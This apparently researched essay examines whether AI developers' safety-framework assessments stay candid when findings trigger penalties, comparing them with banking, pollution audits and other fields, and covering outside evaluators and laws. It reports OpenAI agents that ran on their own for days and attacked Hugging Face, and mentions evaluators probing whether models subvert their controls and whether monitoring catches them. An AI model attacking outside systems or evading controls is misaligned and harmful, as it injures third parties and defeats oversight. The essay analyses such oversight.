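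I find OpenAI's handling of doubt more revealing than the argument over wording. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex* safety report, OpenAI said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but had applied the safeguards anyway. Its evidence on long-range autonomy was also indirect, but there it concluded that the model fell short and that no further safeguards were necessary. The same report says that the model can take on "long-running tasks", though OpenAI may mean something much more demanding by long-range autonomy. If Midas is right that the extra safeguards weren't in place, OpenAI erred on the side of caution only where it was ready to act on its doubts. Anthropic's findings on its weapons thresholds followed a similar pattern.

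The argument about autonomy became harder to make in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could no longer use the same defence for its newer models, although the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

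Johnston and other critics also thought that the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about this but promised a technical report after its review. In August it was still describing GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Johnston acknowledged that the definition of Critical left room for argument, because the attack might not have involved the most severe kind of flaw.

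The original complaint was unresolved when Midas renewed it in July. The California attorney general's office had declined in February to confirm or deny an investigation, and Nolan's July article mentions no ruling. In August, OpenAI began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools. Midas had wanted this sort of protection, but its introduction in August doesn't settle whether the framework had required it in February.

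### Promises too vague to break

Disputes like this are likely to recur, because most frameworks are less specific than OpenAI's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas of equal total weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving firm promises higher scores than statements about what a company "may" do. One researcher proposed each score and others checked it.

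Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The totals depend on a deliberately ambitious standard. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Campos, one of the researchers, had criticised Anthropic's first policy for falling short of practice in other industries, so the study's similar conclusion is unsurprising. The study's findings on particular clauses are more useful than its rankings, and readers can check those findings because the researchers published the quotations behind each score.

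Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical capability thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. None gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None scored above 50% for a clear commitment to halt development if its safeguards were inadequate. The researchers concluded that such wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. An assessor working under a vague threshold rarely needs to slant the evidence, because almost any result is compatible with the threshold.

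Two companies made their frameworks vaguer while the researchers were working. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of what would cross its threshold for automated research, but now referred only to acceleration from "historical rates". It also added a provision letting it consider how much its model would add to the risk from competitors. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes and contrasted them with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which retreated much further but came with a long public explanation.

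The three questions about notice, reasons and timing give different answers for the four most contested changes:

| Change | Notice | Published reasons | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops the promise to define ASL-4 tests | In the changelog, but not in the web summary | One brief argument | Seven weeks before Opus 4 |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders | In both, as "a minor revision" on the web page | Yes, in some detail | Eight days before Opus 4 |
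| xAI drops its draft capability thresholds | No change log | No clear justification | A month after it released Grok 4 |
| OpenAI makes safeguards depend on autonomy | In the model's safety report | It called the old wording ambiguous | At the release of GPT-5.3-Codex |

xAI's change does worst on this test. OpenAI explained itself, but only once the model was out, when the explanation could no longer inform anyone's objection to the release. Anthropic gave the most notice and the fullest reasons, and its change on insiders still came too close to a launch to look like ordinary maintenance.

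Critics did not show in any of these cases that a company had falsified a test result. They mostly complained that it had changed or reinterpreted what the result required. This is consistent with Karnofsky's view that triggers create pressure, but some of that pressure is evidently to change the rules rather than the findings. It also supports part of the argument for triggers, because without a written promise, critics would have had nothing to compare with the new text.

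### Lapses that nobody sees

The public record contains only the lapses that somebody noticed and reported. Outsiders can compare two versions of a policy or see that a report is missing, but few can tell whether a company's testers skipped an elicitation technique or stopped a week early. Anthropic itself took eleven months to notice that its biological filters weren't running on its contractors' platforms.

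Companies that disclose more therefore look worse in the record of known cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic the highest score, 77%, for its commitments to share evaluation results, and Anthropic also accounts for more of the known cases than any other company. This is weak evidence that Anthropic breaks more promises, because critics can find much less to fault when a company has a vague framework and no changelog.

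An outside audit could correct some of this bias, but Anthropic's policy limited its annual outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could establish that the tests finished three days late without judging whether they were good enough to find the danger. G42 has promised annual external audits of its compliance. In the SaferAI study, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

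Staff can see more than auditors, and in 2026 Anthropic gave them a way to ask informally, through its anonymous reporting system, whether something might be a violation. But what they report may not reach the public quickly. In version 2.2 of its policy, the company promised only to release information about noncompliance "periodically". It could also leave lapses that it thought added minimal risk for a quarterly summary to the board, so its judgement of how serious a lapse was affected how soon directors heard about it.

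Critics also affect what companies disclose. Anthropic's October 2024 list of small failures gave them evidence they couldn't have obtained otherwise. If they trust a company that publishes such a list less than one that publishes nothing, they give every developer a reason to keep future lists private.

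## What happens in other fields when a finding carries an automatic penalty

The record of AI developers' findings covers a few companies over about two years, and nobody knows for certain how dangerous any of their models were. Other fields offer better evidence. Banks estimate their own risks, auditors measure factories' emissions, and officials judge foreign governments, knowing that a bad result will trigger a penalty. In some of these fields, researchers could compare the reported result with what later happened or with a second measurement.

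### How banks' own estimates set their capital

A bank must fund part of its business with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. Regulators require more capital for riskier assets. Under the Basel rules, an international standard, large banks may use their own models to estimate much of this risk. A bank that reports more risk must hold more capital, which is expensive, especially for a bank that is already short of it.

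A bank reports a trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. To calculate the capital it needs, it multiplies this figure by the square root of ten, which converts it from a one-day to a ten-day loss, and then by at least three. With a multiplier of three, a bank that reports a figure of $50 million needs about $474 million of capital. If it reports $40 million instead, it needs about $379 million, which is $95 million less.

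Regulators anticipated this temptation. They count an exception for each day in the past year on which a bank lost more than its reported figure. An accurate model should produce two or three a year. The multiplier stays at three for up to four exceptions, then rises to four at the tenth. From the fifth exception, the bank must also prove its model is sound, and after ten, regulators may make it use a harsher standard formula. So a bank that understates its risk can hold less capital now and may have to hold more later, but only if markets move enough to cause too many exceptions.

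### Trading losses at banks short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used these exceptions to look for understated risk in 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. Exceptions are a good test because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger number, and its losses should still exceed that number on one day in a hundred. If exceptions become more common whenever a bank is short of capital, its reporting has probably changed as well as its risks.

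After allowing for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit the whole market, the researchers found that a bank whose capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. The average was 0.54 exceptions per quarter. They roughly estimated that such a bank was understating its risk by about 20%. The effect was larger at banks with big trading businesses, which had more to gain. It was also much larger in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed accurate figures.

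There could be an innocent explanation, since a bank that was unprepared for the financial crisis might have both lost capital and had a bad model. The paper tests this by comparing banks on either side of the point where the multiplier starts to rise. A bank just below that point has a lot to lose from another exception, while a bank just above it is already under scrutiny and has less to lose. Banks with up to three exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 0.28 in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for banks with between four and eight. This fits the incentive explanation, but the second group contained only 24 observations, and banks with many past exceptions may simply have had worse models.

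In the calmer years from 2002 to 2006, by contrast, banks overstated their risk. They had only 0.09 exceptions a quarter, when an accurate model would have produced 0.63. Unexpectedly quiet markets could explain some of this, but the researchers suggest that banks may also have been staying well below the number of exceptions that triggers scrutiny. If so, the same rule made banks too cautious when capital was plentiful and not cautious enough when it was scarce. Similarly, an AI developer subject to a trigger might assess risk candidly while its safeguards are ready and less candidly when they aren't.

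### Two estimates for the same borrower

German banks provided a nearly direct test of what happens when a finding has no consequence. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied how large banks there estimated the chance that a firm would default within a year. In 2007 Germany began to let banks use these estimates to determine how much capital to hold against their loans, but supervisors approved the underlying models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, banks therefore made the same kind of estimate for loans with approved models and loans still waiting for approval, but a higher estimate meant more capital only for the first group.

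Some firms borrowed from more than one bank, so the researchers could compare estimates for the same firm in the same year. Estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than estimates that didn't. For a firm with the median default risk of 0.38%, a bank would report a risk of 0.27 to 0.30%, which lowers the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. Firms whose estimates affected capital also defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. If the banks had used the actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

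The estimates that didn't affect capital lacked this downward bias. This strongly supports Karnofsky's view that people assess risk more candidly when an alarming finding no longer brings them a severe penalty. The comparison is imperfect because banks wanted supervisors to approve their models for the waiting loans, which gave them a reason to keep those estimates accurate. An AI developer that permanently drops a trigger has no such reason.

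The banks probably knew that they were understating the risk, because they charged higher interest on the loans that affected capital. Outsiders could therefore learn something about what a bank believed from the interest rates it charged. They might also learn something about what an AI developer believes by comparing what it tells the public about a model's dangers with what it tells customers and investors about the model's abilities.

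The bias was hard to see in any single estimate. It came from new loans. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved into the group that affected capital, a change supervisors might have noticed. For loans made in the year after the reform, banks underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before. The researchers suspect that banks left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as, perhaps, a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers. The gap between required capital and actual losses was also wider under a version of the rules that gave banks more discretion.

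Another possibility is that a bank with an overly optimistic model offers a firm the best terms and wins its business. New loans would then turn out worse than predicted even if no bank had deliberately understated the risk. The researchers couldn't exclude this, but the higher interest rates suggest it isn't the whole explanation. The problem arose even though supervisors had approved every model. The researchers doubt that models written by the supervisors would have solved it, since banks would have adapted to those too.

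American banks show a similar pattern. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates for loans they had made jointly. The data covered 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's default estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates, especially for private firms, about which outsiders know less. These banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest they charged, which suggests that they had left out information they used to set rates. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reported the same main results.

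This study compares banks with one another, so it can't show whose estimates were right. The researchers also warned that formal comparisons could lead banks to report whatever they expect other banks to report. The same concern applies to comparisons of AI companies' Risk Reports.

In the German study, banks understated risk most for the safest borrowers, but in the American study the link with low capital was strongest for the riskiest. Both teams explain their result by the fact that, under the rules, required capital rises quickly at low levels of risk and more slowly after that. A small understatement therefore saves a lot of capital on a safe borrower, so the German banks had more to gain there. Saving the same amount on a risky borrower takes a larger understatement, so the American banks had to understate more. If the same rule can explain opposite patterns, neither pattern is much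 evidence that banks understated risk on purpose. The link with low capital is better evidence, because all three studies found it.

Like AI developers, banks assess themselves, use complicated methods, and know much more than their supervisors. But a bank that reports slightly more risk has to hold only slightly more capital, whereas an AI developer that crosses a threshold may go from no required action to a pause. Banks understated their risk even though capital requirements rose gradually, so replacing a severe trigger with a series of milder ones might reduce the pressure on AI assessors without ending it.

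### Declining to find a coup

Governments can sometimes avoid a penalty by refusing to make the finding that triggers it. Since the mid-1980s, US law has barred most aid to a government after the military deposes its country's elected leader. In July 2013 Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had won an election a year earlier. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid and wanted to keep its influence there. The law gave the president no power to waive the cut.

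The Obama administration didn't deny that there had been a coup. The State Department said that the law didn't require a formal determination and that making one wasn't in the national interest. In October the administration withheld some weapons and cash anyway, still without calling the takeover a coup.

Officials could hardly have played down the evidence, because the army had announced the takeover on television. When the facts are that clear, refusing to decide may be the only way to avoid the consequence. Officials have decided faster when little was at stake. The State Department called the Myanmar army's February 2021 takeover a coup the next day, but Myanmar's government was receiving little American aid. The department took more than two months to reach the same finding on Niger in 2023, where the United States had troops and a drone base. These are only a few cases, and in Niger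 American diplomats were also trying to get the elected president reinstated.

An AI developer can do much the same if its policy sets no deadline for deciding. Anthropic has had more room to do this since it stopped treating doubt about whether a model had crossed its research threshold as a crossing.

### Overruling the trafficking analysts

Congress requires the State Department to grade countries every year on how well they fight human trafficking. Countries given the lowest grade, Tier 3, may face American sanctions, which the president can waive. A specialist office in the department proposes the grades, and diplomats responsible for relations with each country can object.

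A Reuters investigation based on interviews with more than a dozen people found that senior diplomats had repeatedly overruled the specialists and pressed them to give 14 strategically important countries better grades (The Japan Times, August 2015). The specialists had disagreed with diplomats about 17 countries and prevailed on only three, according to a Reuters passage in Hot Air's *Revealed* (2015). Washington Free Beacon's *Former Officials* noted that they usually won more than half of such disputes.

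The State Department's human trafficking experts had wanted to put Malaysia, Cuba and China in Tier 3. Mother Jones' *State Department Officials Overruled Their Own Human Trafficking Experts* (2015) reports that all three instead went on a watch list one step higher, for countries making significant efforts but needing special scrutiny. A law passed earlier that year would have barred Malaysia, if placed in Tier 3, from talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that President Obama wanted, according to The Washington Diplomat's *State Department Faces Backlash Over Politicized Trafficking Report*. Many people saw Cuba's better grade as a reward for improving relations with the United States.

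The State Department denied that politics had influenced the grades, and specialists can be wrong. It's also hard to separate the effect of sanctions from the embarrassment of a low grade. The trade law might explain Malaysia's grade, but it can't explain the other thirteen. Still, the specialists went from winning more than half of disputes to winning three out of 17, and it's hard to attribute that drop to a sudden decline in the quality of their work.

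If Reuters was right, the specialists gave candid assessments, but the published grades didn't reflect them. The public learned about the disagreement only because people inside the government talked to reporters. Testers at an AI company could likewise report a danger frankly to executives who then decide what the company will say it found.

### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made assessments much more honest without reducing the penalties for a bad result. Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution on three visits. The regulator could punish plants harshly, and in the year before the experiment it cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the study.

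There were also rules to keep auditors honest. They could lose their certification for filing an inaccurate report, and they couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) showed in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these rules achieved little. The researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same plants, usually within a couple of weeks.

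For airborne particles, the auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Only 19% of the independent readings fell in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the independent staff found 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Some auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements, because plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

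Critics of AI developers could look for similar clusters just below a threshold, but they would need many more findings than developers have published. A single near miss, such as Claude Opus 4.5's score on hard software problems, means little. The researchers in Gujarat had hundreds of readings and could measure the pollution again.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part in the experiment. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which lasted two years and changed four things:

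- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer choose a lenient one.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant. The fee was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover a typical audit.
- Independent staff rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

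The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the independent checks. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

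The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonuses began, so paying for accuracy probably helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised the timing. They argue that the changes depended on one another. Rechecks alone would have been weak if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency, and higher pay alone wouldn't have stopped plants from offering bribes.

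The experiment raised the chance of exposure but left the penalty for a bad finding in place. It also stopped plants from rewarding auditors for good news. Its success is the best evidence that assessors can be candid even when severe penalties remain. But better checks on reports don't help when a company avoids the assessment altogether. Around 30% of the plants submitted no audit, and the new system made no significant difference to that.

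Outside auditors inspected the plants in Gujarat, whereas AI developers still do most of their own testing. A closer comparison would be a plant that measures its own emissions and reports the results to the regulator.

### Lower penalties for pilots who report their errors

American aviation instead reduced the penalty for people who report themselves. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. It began running the system because pilots didn't trust a similar one that the FAA had started a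 year earlier.

When a pilot reports an error, the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it waives the penalty. Anthropic did something similar when it kept assessing its models against thresholds but dropped its promise to pause. But a pilot who stays silent risks the full penalty, whereas Anthropic no longer faces an automatic pause after an alarming finding, whether or not it looks hard for danger. A regulator would come closer to the aviation system by treating AI developers more leniently for lapses they disclose than for lapses others discover.

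Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent NASA well over a million reports, many of which describe mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. The reports show that people will describe their own mistakes when they have legal protection and trust whoever receives the report. But nobody has measured the reporting system's effect on candour, so it can't be compared with the results of the experiment in Gujarat. There is no comparison group of similar pilots without legal protection, and nobody knows how many errors go unreported. NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, and some pilots may report only the errors that they think the FAA has already seen.

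### How anyone learns the truth

These fields differ in what assessors did to avoid a costly finding, and in how easily anyone could catch them.

| Setting | What assessors or their superiors did | What improved candour | How the truth could emerge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank trading | Shaded estimates when capital was scarce | Nothing that the study tested | Trading losses over the following months |
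| German bank loans | Shaded estimates that affected capital | Estimates were less biased when they had no effect on capital | Defaults over the following year |
| Coup in Egypt | Refused to make a finding | Nothing | Everyone could see it at once |
| Trafficking grades | Reportedly overruled the specialists | Nothing | Insiders spoke to reporters |
| Pollution audits | Reported false readings just below the limit | Random assignment, central payment, rechecks and bonuses | A second measurement within weeks |
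| Pilots' errors | Probably left some errors unreported | Lower penalties and confidentiality, though nobody has measured how much | Sometimes radar or witnesses, often never |

Among AI assessments, those of cybersecurity are most like the pollution audits, because another team can repeat the test and see whether the attack works. Assessments of automated research are more like lending, because the pace of progress over the next year will show whether they were roughly right, if people agree on how fast progress would have been without AI.

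None of these fields has a good equivalent to the risk of biological weapons. If no attack happens, the model may have been harmless, or it may have been dangerous but nobody tried to misuse it. An outside team can repeat the developer's tests on the same model, which is easier than measuring a plant whose emissions change from day to day. But the repeated tests would still use a substitute for the real task. The team could find that the developer had skipped an obvious technique and still not know whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

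Banks also make far more estimates than AI developers do. One default doesn't show whether a bank was wrong to put a firm's risk at 0.3%, but a bias becomes visible across thousands of loans. A developer assesses only a few important models a year, so its record on the main thresholds may never be long enough to reveal a bias. It could build a longer record by publishing many smaller forecasts, such as how long outside testers will need to get past its filters or how well its next model will do on a given test, and letting others count how often it was wrong.

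## Outside assessors and legal duties of truthfulness

Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once the plants they audited could no longer choose and pay them. AI developers have begun to let outsiders check their risk assessments, and several governments have made it illegal to mislead people about them. Both changes make it riskier for a developer to slant an assessment. But the developer usually still judges the risk itself and chooses who checks that judgment.

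### When Anthropic must accept a review

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has required an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. Under the July edition, redactions are significant if they would stop a reader of the public version from judging whether to agree with the report's conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review.

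The first condition is circular. A reviewer would be most useful for checking whether a model has crossed the research threshold, but Anthropic does not have to call one in until it has concluded that the model has crossed it. If Anthropic's conclusion that a model has not crossed the threshold is mistaken or slanted, Anthropic has no duty to have anyone check it unless the Trust suspects a problem.

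The second condition also has a gap, because a company can keep important evidence from readers by leaving it out of the report instead of redacting it. When METR examined the automated research section of the February Risk Report, it found no redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. Yet according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

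Anthropic says it is cautious because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews, and it is treating them as an experiment. That was a fair reason in February 2026, since a compulsory review by someone unqualified would be a formality, but the reason gets weaker with each review Anthropic completes. Karnofsky's own argument for outside reviewers, that they lack the company's incentives, also supports bringing them in while the finding is still in doubt.

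The terms are better once a full review begins. The reviewer gets the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

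### What the reviewers changed

Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum. Although it has never declared a model highly capable, METR reviewed all or part of three of its reports between October 2025 and May 2026.

For the first, the pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees. METR endorsed the overall rating but doubted some of the argument and evidence. It also warned that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review.

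The second review covered the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) assessed the version of 11 February and then a revised version it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version. METR published both reviews together and explained how they differed, so readers could follow how the report had changed during the review. But it published them on 12 March, after customers had been using the model for more than a month.

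In the third review, METR found that the staff survey was weak support for a conclusion that was probably right. Customers, rivals and regulators can rarely catch this kind of flaw.

These reviews seem to have affected Anthropic's arguments more than its ratings, which stayed at "very low" until August, when the company was assessing stronger models. METR disagreed about the research threshold in November, but the policy did not require Anthropic to accept METR's conclusion.

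Weapons assessments have had less outside scrutiny. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report and began reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, whereas METR does not. This lets Anthropic hold back criticism as well as details that could help someone build a weapon. A right to redact those details would be enough to address the weapons risk. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

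### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. During an assessment, such evaluators could see which tests a team chose not to run, or how it came to report a doubtful result with confidence.

The companies then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. Both sought significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly like that of its own risk assessors. The access excludes customer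 data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content.

OpenAI announced its first group a month later, on 16 November. It chose four organisations and gave each a different task:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors.
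- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.
- METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and examine whether the company's monitoring can recognise it.
- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough. In 2027 it also plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

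Transluce's second task, which will start last, is the most directly relevant to triggers because it concerns how evidence leads to a decision.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI shows how much access a company can grant while keeping control of the inquiry. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They can see training data, code and unfinished versions of models, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that this covers only the models, periods and questions both sides have agreed on. OpenAI chooses which employees the Apollo staff may speak to freely. It can withhold information for security, to protect intellectual property or because sharing is technically difficult, though it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish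 its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published to support them.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She valued interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

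Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in late September, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. This is a small example of the problem with quiet changes, since a company can truthfully say it is keeping one commitment while readers forget another.

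Apollo can partly make up for these limits because OpenAI agreed to let it publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, a practice Apollo calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI withholds a set of records, Apollo can tell readers that its conclusions don't cover them. A reviewer without this right might give a company more credibility than the evidence supports.

### Who chooses and who pays

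Both companies choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did. Anthropic's policy gives the Trust a veto over who reviews its Risk Reports, but nobody assigns reviewers at random, pays them from a common fund or has a second team recheck their work.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its assessments. It discloses in *Featured Research* that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free use of them. It therefore still depends on these companies, since it would have little to evaluate if they stopped giving it access. So far this hasn't visibly softened its reviews. METR criticised Anthropic's February report in May, got much deeper access in October, and disagreed with the company more seriously in November.

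Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work while having other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fee, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, may do good work. But an Accenture manager considering a harsh finding would have to think about the partnership as well as the evidence.

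### What the laws punish

Companies adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and governments then used them as a basis for legislation. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first such law in the United States, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework. They must also send the state a risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

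Two further duties matter more for candour. A large developer must follow its published framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it is complying with the framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

If a weapons trial with novices produced a dangerous result, a company that hid it would break the law. If the company reported only "no significant effect" from a trial too small to detect one, a prosecutor could call that misleading, but the company could answer that its scientists honestly thought the wording was fair. If it never ran the trial, it would probably have done nothing illegal unless its framework promised one. The law does more about quiet changes to a framework, because a developer must publish any material change within 30 days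 and justify it.

SB 53 sets no capability threshold of its own, but it can turn a company's trigger into a legal duty. A company that promises specific actions is therefore bound more tightly than one that makes vaguer promises. OpenAI could break California law if it failed to halt development of a Critical model when its framework required it to. Anthropic no longer makes an equivalent promise, so California has no similar commitment to enforce against it.

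This gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since a phrase like "meaningful uplift" is much harder to enforce than a number. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation, which is little compared with the revenue from a major model. But a company's lawyers may worry more about the publicity and the other lawsuits that could follow an official finding that the company broke its commitments.

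There is no good evidence yet that SB 53 has had this effect. Anthropic replaced its policy less than two months after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had started pushing for the rewrite seven months before the governor signed the law. xAI had also dropped its draft thresholds before the signing. Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so the legally binding text may differ from the policy most people read.

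New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California in requiring developers to publish frameworks and prohibiting misleading statements. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 contained a trigger, since it banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban, so it shares SB 53's weakness that developers largely write the promises the state can enforce.

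Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. Checking whether the company's tests could have detected the danger would do more for candour, but auditors would need expertise and access that even METR has only recently obtained.

The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to restoring a general trigger. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks to be acceptable. These are large-scale risks such as help with weapons or loss of control. The signatory sets its own criteria for that judgement, but it must define measurable levels of risk and allow a safety margin. The Code also generally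 calls for independent outside evaluators. These requirements allow less vagueness than the American laws do.

The Code also recreates the problem that Karnofsky complained about, because a developer that wants to proceed must conclude that the risk is acceptable. But in the European system, the regulator can check that conclusion. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself, and could therefore make its own finding about the risk instead of relying on the developer's. It can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, including for supplying misleading information. Its power to fine these developers began only in August 2026.

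### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, reportedly under older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition and doesn't mention SB 53. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had looked like a possible first test of SB 53. OpenAI had told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

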